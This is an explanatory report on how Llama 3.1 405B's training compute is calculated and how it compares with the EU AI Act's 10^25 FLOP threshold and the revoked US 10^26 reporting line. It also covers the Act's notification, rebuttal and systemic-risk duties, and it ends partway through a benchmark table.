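# Llama 3.1 405B and the Training-Compute Thresholds in EU and US Rules

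## The model, the measure and the two legal lines

Llama 3.1 405B is a large language model that Meta, the US company that owns Facebook and WhatsApp, released on 23 July 2024. Meta put the model's 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned, online for download under its own licence. Training the model took about 3.8×10^25 arithmetic operations. Governments had begun to use such totals to identify AI models that call for closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a threshold of 10^25 operations, which Llama 3.1 405B exceeds. In the United States, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26, which the model does not reach. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

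Both legal lines measure the computation used to train a model before its release. Once a downloadable model is released, other people can copy it, retrain it and use its output to build smaller models, all out of the developer's sight. People disagree about how well a count of training operations serves as a basis for governing such a model. Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test case because Meta published its count.

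### The model

A language model works on tokens, short units of text such as a word or part of a word. In training, software splits a body of text into tokens, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to reduce the prediction errors.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes two stages of training. Pre-training, the much larger stage, teaches the model to predict text. For the 405B model the team used 15.6 trillion tokens, roughly half of them general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in languages other than English. A shorter continuation of pre-training then increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions. The team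 ran several rounds of it, each time fine-tuning the model on example requests and answers and then training it towards the answers that people preferred. The team also added tool use and safety measures at this stage. Meta released both the pre-trained model and the finished "Instruct" version.

The figure of 3.8×10^25 covers pre-training. The EU's count, which the AI Act calls the "cumulative amount of computation", also includes fine-tuning and some of the computation used to generate training data.

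Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses every parameter to process every token. The main alternative, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so a model of the same size takes fewer operations to train. Meta's team chose the dense design because it trains more stably. Training took almost fifty times as many operations as it did for the largest Llama 2 model, and used more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

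Meta released the 405B model beside upgraded versions of two smaller ones, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), called the largest "the first frontier-level open source AI model". The company's own test results mostly support "frontier-level" as of July 2024. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Llama Team reported 51.1% for the 405B model, against 53.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 59.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three were within a point of each other, with Llama slightly ahead. These are a developer's measurements of its own product, and the team described the model more cautiously than the announcement did, as close to matching the state of the art. The comparison has some legal relevance because the AI Act's stricter class is for models that match or exceed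 the most advanced ones.

Meta calls Llama 3.1 405B open source. A more neutral term is open-weight, which describes any model whose trained parameters people can download, whatever the licence permits. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further on new data without sharing that data with Meta. The 405B model needs large machines. Meta compressed the weights from 16 bits per number to 8 so that the model would fit on a single server, and conceded that the average developer would find it challenging to use. The company also changed its licence to let developers use the model's outputs to improve other models, and it promoted distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, as a reason to use the 405B version.

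### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point number is a computer's form of scientific notation. It has a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point, so one format can hold both very small and very large values. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, such as one multiplication. This definition comes from Article 3 of the AI Act and matches, word for word, the one in Biden's order as printed in the Federal Register (2023). The two legal thresholds still differ slightly in what they count, because the American one also included operations on whole numbers.

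FLOP measures a total number of operations and FLOP/s measures operations per second, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. The usual abbreviations are easy to confuse. Meta's team writes "FLOPs" for a total, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on limiting AI development, uses "FLOPS" for a rate.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the H100 chip's peak rate as 989 trillion FLOP/s. If it could sustain that rate, a single H100 would need about 1,200 years to perform the 3.8×10^25 operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Meta finished far sooner by using thousands of chips at once, but a tenth of the chips running ten times as long would have performed the same total, so a faster data centre does not by itself push a model over a legal line.

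Biden's order set one threshold for models, a total of 10^26 operations, and another for the speed of hardware. Owners of a computing cluster able to reach 10^20 operations per second had to report it. At that rate, with no losses, a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Regulators want to know early what a new model can do. But EU legislators acknowledged in Recital 111 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, that a model's full range of capabilities may be understood only once it is on the market. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model, can be estimated much sooner, because a developer has to settle the size of the model and the amount of data, and reserve the chips, before a large run can start. The Commission therefore expects companies to estimate the total before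 pre-training begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the legal threshold. The notification consists mainly of a number with two significant figures and an explanation of how the company calculated it. This doesn't require anyone to run the model, agree on a benchmark or decide what counts as a dangerous ability.

Training compute is also a convenient measure because it is typically proportional to the parameter count multiplied by the number of training examples, so one threshold can replace separate limits on model size and data. The Commission gives this as a reason for using compute, but calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

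Other writers accept much the same trade-off. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which entities get more scrutiny if a measured quantity is above a set value. It describes useful thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler treat compute as an initial filter. Some mistakes are tolerable in a filter if someone examines the models it catches more closely, though that review won't correct its mistakes about models it lets through.

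The most obvious weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability as algorithms improve. Models trained with the same amount of compute therefore gradually become more capable. EU legislators foresaw this and gave the Commission power to amend the threshold without a new act of Parliament. The threshold in the consolidated text of July 2026 was still 10^25 operations.

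### The lines on one scale

On a scale of powers of ten, each step up in the exponent means ten times as many operations.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it marks | Compared with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | The Commission's indicative mark for a general-purpose AI model | 380 times smaller |
| 10^25 | The EU line for presumed systemic risk | 3.8 times smaller |
| 3.8×10^25 | Pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B | – |
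| 10^26 | The US reporting line, revoked in January 2025 | 2.6 times larger |

The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is a rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose AI models. The AI Act defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but gives no number. In non-binding guidelines, the Commission set the threshold at more than 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. A model can still be general-purpose below the threshold or fall outside the category above it. For instance, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it performs one narrow task.

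The two thresholds have different legal effects. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. In the US, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the federal government. That figure was to apply until the department wrote its own technical conditions.

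The Commission accepts compute estimates with a 30% margin of error, and an error of that size in Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B would still leave the model above the EU's higher threshold and below the US one. The smaller models in the release were trained on about the same amount of text, so their pre-training compute should shrink roughly in proportion to their parameters, to something like 6×10^24 FLOP for the 70B model and 7×10^23 for the 8B. Both are well above the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, but on pre-training alone neither reaches the EU's higher threshold.

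In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, published a few months before the model's release, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated what training runs at the two thresholds would cost. Clark assumed H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their peak, and added 50% for failures and bugs. A run of 10^25 operations then costs about $10 million, and one of 10^26 about $100 million. On the same assumptions, Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8×10^25 operations would cost about $40 million. That is probably too low, because Clark also assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast as 16-bit, and Meta's original weights were in 16-bit form. These estimates exclude salaries, data and the experiments that precede a final run.

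### Dates

The European dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the date in the last entry, which comes from the Commission's 2025 notice on the guidelines.

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the reporting line at 10^26 operations.
- **23 July 2024:** Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force, nine days after the release.
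- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 (2025).
- **2 August 2025:** The EU's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's powers to enforce those rules begin.
- **2 August 2027:** Deadline for providers to comply for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

On the day of the release, Meta had no obligations under either threshold for this model. The US threshold was in force, but the model was below it. The model was well above the EU threshold, but the Act had not yet entered into force, and its rules for such models were still a year away.

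The US federal reporting threshold no longer exists. Trump signed another order on advanced AI in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), government agencies are to identify the models the order covers by testing their cyber capabilities, and companies then choose whether to submit those models for review. The EU threshold has not changed, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, though it is hard to see how a provider could recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

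EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems, a separate category covering particular uses of AI. They did not change the dates for general-purpose models, as the law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor noted in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Llama 3.1 405B came out a year before the August 2025 cut-off, so it has the later deadline, which was eight months away in December 2026.

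## How the 3.8×10^25 figure is calculated and what counts toward it

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to recalculate its training compute. The European Commission describes two methods in an annex to its guidelines. One adds up the operations that the model's design requires, and the other works from the number of chips and how long they ran. Providers may use either, or any other method that is accurate enough. For this model, the first method gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and the second gives 4.2 to 4.7×10^25 FLOP.

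### Counting from the model's design

For a large dense language model, the Commission's approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives

C ≈ 6 × 405×10^9 × 15.6×10^12 ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, divides these operations between a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the model computes a prediction. The chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many. For each parameter, the chip does one multiplication and addition to carry the error back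 to the previous layer, and another to find how that parameter should change. The two forward and four backward operations add up to six, so training the 405B model takes about 2.4 trillion operations per token.

Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because chips can execute the pair as a single instruction. Epoch AI counts them as two, which matches how chip makers usually state speeds. Counting them as one would halve Llama's total to 1.9×10^25, still above the EU threshold.

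The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. This part grows with the length of the text instead of the number of parameters. NVIDIA's published training benchmark for the same model includes it and counts 2.65 trillion operations per token for passages of 8,192 tokens. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, that makes 4.1×10^25 operations, 9% more than the formula gives. NVIDIA's count is somewhat high because it assumes each token is compared with the whole passage, when the model compares it only with earlier tokens. Halving the attention part reduces the difference to about 5%.

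Meta's team also used about 800 billion tokens to extend the context to 128,000 tokens, a length at which attention takes much more compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* suggests that these tokens were in addition to the 15.6 trillion. If so, they add 2×10^24 FLOP by the short formula and at most 4.6×10^24 with attention counted in full.

### Counting from the chips

The second method multiplies four quantities:

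C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. In its model card for the Llama 3.1 family, Meta gives N and L multiplied together, as 30.84 million hours of H100 time. H has to be the peak speed for the number format used in training. Meta's utilisation figures refer to a 16-bit format, so H is 989 trillion FLOP/s, the H100's peak in that format.

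Chips in a large training run fall well short of their peak because they spend time moving data through memory and waiting for results from other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30% to 50%. Meta's team measured 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% on 16,384 chips with the longest texts. With that range, the hardware method gives

30.84×10^6 hours × 3,600 s × 989×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.38 to 0.43 ≈ 4.2 to 4.7×10^25 FLOP.

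That is 10% to 25% above the figure from the model's design, most likely because the GPU-hours cover more than the main run. They equal 78 days on 16,384 chips, but 3.8×10^25 operations would take 67 days at the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta measured on a cluster of that size. Interruptions could account for much of the difference. In one 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 of them, 419 unplanned, and reported that effective training time was just over 90% of elapsed time. If the GPU-hours include the lost time, it would account for up to eight days. The long-context stage would take roughly another four days or more, and the total may also include post-training. Meta's model card doesn't break down the hours, but these items are easily large enough to explain the difference.

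When information about both the model's design and its training hardware is available, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the design, because a hardware estimate usually requires guessing the utilisation. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI puts Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, calculated from parameters and data, and rates the estimate as high-precision.

### Operations performed and hardware capacity

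At 100% utilisation, the same GPU-hours would have produced 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which is above the US threshold. But the EU and US thresholds both count only the operations used for training, not those the chips could have performed.

The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes a hardware method that multiplies total chip-days by the chip's peak performance, with no allowance for utilisation. The Forum considers this a legitimate first check but says a count based on the model's design is more precise. For Llama 3.1 405B, the first check would have wrongly put the model above the US threshold.

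Capacity also depends on how efficiently a developer uses its chips. In NVIDIA's benchmark, the 405B model trained at 54% to 55% utilisation on clusters of 576 to 2,304 H100s. At that pace 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 21 million GPU-hours, a third fewer than Meta reported, and the chips' capacity over those hours would be about 7.5×10^25 FLOP. So a capacity rule set at 10^26 would have caught Meta's run and missed a more efficient run that produced the same model. (NVIDIA's benchmark lasts only 50 training steps on a smaller cluster, so it avoids most of the breakdowns that Meta had to deal with.)

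### The margin of error

The Commission lets providers use their best judgement to decide whether an estimate falls within the 30% margin, and expects them to document their assumptions. A 30% margin around 3.8×10^25 gives a range of 2.7×10^25 to 4.9×10^25. The same margin raises the highest hardware estimate from 4.7×10^25 to 6.1×10^25. The model therefore stays between the EU threshold of 10^25 and the US threshold of 10^26 under either method.

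The margin of error matters much more for a model close to a threshold. With a 30% error either way, a model with a reported figure between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 could be above or below the EU threshold.

### What the EU count includes

The guidelines use "training compute" in two senses. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the Commission uses the wider cumulative count, in which providers should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table applies the Commission's examples to Meta's work on the 405B model.

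| Activity | In the EU count? | In Meta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | 15.6 trillion tokens, and about 800 billion at longer context |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Six rounds |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Typically 10 to 30 answers per prompt, with the best one kept |
| Training weights that are later merged into the model | Yes | Averages of several fine-tuned versions |
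| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | – |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | Benchmark and safety tests |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Small runs used to choose the model's size |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | The reward model that scored candidate answers |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | – |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | Not needed for texts of 8,000 tokens |

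Discarded samples count because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100. Failed experiments don't count, because they improve the model only through what the researchers learn from them. The treatment of distillation has larger consequences, since a small model can benefit from one trained with much more compute without adding that compute to its own total.

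A developer short of memory can discard activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing all of them repeats the forward pass and adds about a third to the chips' work without improving the model. The Frontier Model Forum also excludes this recomputation, along with discarded versions of a model. Both bodies count every operation equally whatever its numerical precision, so a developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic finishes sooner but reports the same total. They differ more on how much error to allow. The Forum would allow approximations that change the total by less than 5%, and leaving out attention for Llama 3.1 405B would already reach or exceed that limit.

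Some of Meta's compute is hard to classify. Meta copied the model partway through pre-training and trained the copy on another trillion tokens, mostly code. It used this "code expert" to help collect human annotations, generate synthetic examples and select answers. If the copy had 405 billion parameters, training it took about 2.4×10^24 FLOP. Running it to produce private training data clearly counts. Training it probably doesn't, because it served much like an auxiliary model or a parent in distillation, though it might count under the general rule that includes compute contributing to capabilities. Including the training would raise the total by only 6%.

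### Whether post-training changes the total

Meta's paper has enough detail for a rough upper estimate of what fine-tuning and synthetic data add to the pre-training total. In each round, the team fine-tuned its largest models for 8,500 to 9,000 steps. If each step processed 16 million tokens, the batch size for most of pre-training and a generous assumption for fine-tuning, one round takes about 3.5×10^23 FLOP and six rounds take 2.1×10^24. The training on preferred answers that followed used fewer steps but somewhat more compute per token, because a frozen copy of the model also has to process each token. On the same assumption, it adds less than 3×10^24 FLOP.

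Generating synthetic data adds very little compute. It requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter, or about 8×10^11 FLOP per token for the 405B model. The team produced more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. If each were 1,000 tokens long and the team discarded 29 attempts for every one it kept, generating them would have taken about 7×10^22 FLOP, less than 0.2% of pre-training compute.

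With the long-context stage included, the short formula gives a cumulative total of at most about 4.5×10^25 FLOP. For synthetic data alone to push the total past 10^26, Meta would have had to generate about 77 trillion tokens, roughly five times as many as it used in pre-training.

This balance was normal for its time. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of total training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers have since relied more on synthetic data, distillation and post-training for reasoning, which can also use a lot of compute. A newer model's pre-training figure may therefore be well below its cumulative total.

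### The smaller models

Meta's model card says the whole family was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Using 15 trillion, the short formula puts only the 405B above 10^25 FLOP, but the hardware method gives a figure for the 70B that is much closer to that threshold than the formula's.

| Model | From the design (FLOP) | H100 GPU-hours | From the chips, at 38–43% utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
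| 8B | 7×10^23 | 1.46 million | 2.0 to 2.2×10^24 |
| 70B | 6×10^24 | 7.0 million | 0.95 to 1.07×10^25 |
| 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 30.84 million | 4.2 to 4.7×10^25 |

The last column uses the utilisation that Meta measured for the 405B model, so it probably overstates the compute for the 70B and 8B. To match the totals calculated from the models' design, the 70B would have had to run at about 25% utilisation and the 8B at 14%. Those rates are low, so some of the GPU-hours for the smaller models probably went to other work, perhaps including post-training. Attention also explains part of the gap, because it makes up a larger share of the compute in smaller models. For the 70B, it adds as much as 15% to the design-based total at the normal text length.

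The count from the design is the better guide because it doesn't depend on an unknown utilisation rate. It puts the 70B below the 10^25 threshold, and even if the true figure were 30% higher, it would be only about 8×10^24. The EU's wider count is also unlikely to bring the 70B up to the threshold. Meta did use the 405B model to improve the smaller ones in post-training, but the 70B would reach 10^25 only if Meta had used the 405B to generate more than four trillion tokens of private data. Still, the 70B is close enough to the threshold that a provider in Meta's position should check its own logs before relying on the formula.

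### How Meta chose the size

Meta started with a pre-training budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP and derived the model's size from it. Compute is roughly 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on less text. Meta used scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs and extended to large ones, to find the best balance between model size and training text.

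It first trained models of between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, at budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. At each budget it tried several sizes, measured the prediction error of each model on text held back from training, and fitted a curve to find the combination with the lowest error. It then fitted a power law to these best combinations,

N*(C) = A × C^α

where N* is the best number of training tokens for a budget C, and A and α are constants estimated from the runs. Extended to 3.8×10^25 FLOP, a budget 3,800 times larger than any in the experiments, the law suggested a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. (Anyone who puts the published constants, A = 0.29 and α = 0.53, into the formula will get only about 10 trillion tokens. The mismatch doesn't affect the compute total.) The team also found that at larger budgets the error changes little around the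 best size, so it could settle on 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens without losing much.

Meta trained the smaller models on far more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, about 210 for the 70B and 1,900 for the 8B, compared with 39 for the 405B. This uses training compute inefficiently but produces a better model for a given running cost.

Meta also used the small runs to forecast the 405B model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, before pre-training began, and the forecast was only slightly too low. It did not need to forecast the compute total, because it had fixed a budget of nearly four times the EU threshold before the main run started. The AI Act's notification duty relies on providers having this kind of advance knowledge.

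## What the EU presumption of systemic risk required

Under the AI Act, a provider that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission. Unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception, it must also test the model, manage its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Article 51 defines the class of models, Article 52 sets out the procedure and Article 55 lists the extra duties. These rules did not yet apply when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, but Meta published enough about the model to show how they would work in practice.

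### From compute to systemic risk

Exceeding 10^25 FLOP, having high-impact capabilities and presenting systemic risk are three different things, though people often conflate them. Only the first can be determined by arithmetic alone. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so identifying them requires comparing a model with its competitors. Systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

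Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but the provider can try to show that it doesn't. A company that spent 2×10^25 FLOP on a badly designed model, for example, might end up with one that performs no better than much smaller models. Any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the systemic-risk class from the moment it has them, and the Commission doesn't have to take a decision or find a specific danger first. The Commission accepts, however, that a model could have such capabilities without presenting systemic risk, though it gives no example.

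Recital 111, as the European Commission publishes it, omits the middle step and describes the threshold as leading to a presumption of systemic risk. The practical result is usually the same, but the difference matters when a provider contests the classification, because the provider can then dispute either of the two inferences.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) criticise this definition of systemic risk in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They point out that manipulation, discrimination and false statements can do widespread damage whichever model produces them, and see no clear reason to call these risks systemic only when they come from the most advanced models. They also warn that a compute threshold may cover a large model that few institutions depend on and miss a small one embedded in critical infrastructure. Their first objection applies to Llama 3.1 405B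 as it ages, because the model could lose its high-impact capabilities in the legal sense when competitors improve, even though it can still do everything it could before.

### Notifying the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the notification deadline as two weeks after a model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. Meta set its compute budget in advance, so under these rules it would have had to notify before or around the start of training. Waiting until the model reached the threshold would have gained Meta little time. At the speed Meta measured on 16,384 chips, the run would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days of uninterrupted training, when the model had processed roughly 4 trillion of its 15.6 trillion tokens.

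A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must still keep track of the model's training compute. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts, including changes made after release, as development of the same model. So Meta would have had to track the compute for its 70B model, which had used about 6×10^24 FLOP, for as long as it kept developing the model.

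Providers send notifications through EU SEND, a secure document platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The table shows what Meta could have entered for the 405B model, based on the Commission's list of notification contents and the details in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

| Item | When the Commission wants it | Entry for Llama 3.1 405B |
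|---|---|---|
| Cumulative training compute, to two significant figures | Always | 3.8×10^25 FLOP for pre-training, at most about 4.5×10^25 with later stages |
| Method of estimation | Always | 6 × parameters × tokens, leaving out part of the attention computation |
| Achieved or forecast capabilities | If contesting | Benchmark scores, or forecasts from small training runs |
| Architecture and size | If contesting | Dense transformer with 405 billion parameters |
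| Training data and curation | If contesting | 15.6 trillion tokens, with knowledge up to the end of 2023; duplicates and low-quality text filtered out |
| Training techniques | If contesting | Next-token prediction, then fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences |
| Inputs and outputs | If contesting | Text, in at least eight languages |
| Tools and context length | If contesting | Tool use; up to 128,000 tokens |

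A notification would have needed a single compute figure, so Meta would have had to add the compute for its planned fine-tuning and synthetic data generation to the pre-training total, or explain why this would not change the total at two significant figures.

The Commission depends heavily on what providers declare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter in which three civil-society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such declarations, including those about compute. Meta's compute total for Llama 3.1 405B would be easy to verify, since anyone can check it against the model's published parameters, tokens and chip-hours, but many developers publish much less.

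If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The provider's duties still date from when the model met the condition. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. Under Article 52 it must show that its model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks. The simpler argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to those capabilities, so a model without them can't present it. The provider can also concede that the model is among the most advanced and argue on other grounds that it presents no systemic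 risks.

The burden of proof is on the provider. The European Commission doesn't need to show that the model is advanced or dangerous, and says it will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. A provider with mixed evidence would therefore probably lose. The provider does have the right to see and respond to a draft rejection, to access the file, and to receive reasons for the decision.

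Existing or planned safeguards don't count as grounds for an exception. Meta released the 405B model alongside Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs. Under the guidelines, Meta could cite Llama Guard as part of its work to reduce systemic risk, but not as a reason to take the model out of the systemic-risk class. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses risks, which its provider must keep assessing and mitigating. If safeguards were enough to remove a model from the class, the provider would no longer have an Article 55 duty to maintain them. The approach makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because people who download it can run it without Llama Guard.

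Contesting the presumption of systemic risk doesn't suspend the provider's duties. They apply from the time the model meets the condition for systemic-risk classification, and if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, they end only on the day it informs the provider. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so if filing suspended the duties, a provider would have an incentive to file even a weak case. For a model with downloadable weights, the delay could then last until after release, when a rejection would come too late to control who gets the model.

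After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that it gave seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It also keeps the separate power to designate the model.

### Designating models below the line

The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if it is as capable or as influential as the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria are in Annex XIII. The list in Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111 also mentions the number of business and end users, how autonomously the model can act, how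 well it scales, and which tools it can use.

Llama 3.1 70B shows why the Act needs this route. Its estimated pre-training compute is about 40% below the threshold, yet on Meta's tests it outscored a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions (46.7% to 41.4%) and competition mathematics (68.0% to 64.5%). That version was no longer OpenAI's best model by July 2024, so the scores would not have been conclusive, but they would have been a reason to look more closely at a model that the compute threshold did not flag.

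For a model designated under Annex XIII, the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation.

It is still unclear how the Commission would weigh the criteria. In October 2025 its Joint Research Centre published six studies on the rules for general-purpose models, including one on reach as a criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But an internal note from early 2026 gave reviewing the compute threshold a higher priority than the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Until the Commission adopts other benchmarks, compute will be the main way to identify these models.

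### What providers have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, whatever the model's risk class. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four:

- Keep technical documentation on how the provider trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request.
- Give companies that build the model into their products enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
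- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

A provider outside the EU, such as Meta, must also appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

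Meta's paper already contains much of the technical information, including the architecture, the data mix and test results. It describes where the training text came from only in general terms, as a variety of sources, with much of the text from the web, so the public summary would probably have been the bigger change for Meta.

Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The wording below follows artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

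The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. For an open-weight model, a realistic test would also cover what people can do after retraining it, though Article 55 doesn't explicitly require this.

The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it. The European Commission expects providers to do this throughout the model's life, with fuller reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions. Publishing the weights would clearly be such a decision.

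The provider of a model with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search its logs for misuse, but Meta has no logs for copies of Llama 3.1 405B on other people's machines, so it would have to rely mainly on reports from users, researchers and the press.

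Finally, the provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission's *General FAQ* cites theft and misuse as reasons for this duty. Protecting the weights from theft is clearly useful from training until release. Once anyone can download them, there is little left to steal, although a provider could still protect the servers and the official files from tampering.

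Most of the detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, which providers may use to show compliance. Providers that follow it must decide who in the company oversees systemic risk, who is responsible for managing it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

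The Code gives providers less legal protection than an official European standard would. Only a standard gives a legal presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. Providers that don't sign the Code must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. In August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on compliance, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, writes lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

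### Could Meta have rebutted the presumption in 2024?

If the rules had applied in July 2024, Meta's best argument would have been that Llama 3.1 405B did not match the most advanced models. Meta's own test results suggest that it did. The table gives selected scores, in per cent, from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
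| MMLU (with reasoning steps) | Knowledge across many subjects | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 88.6 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
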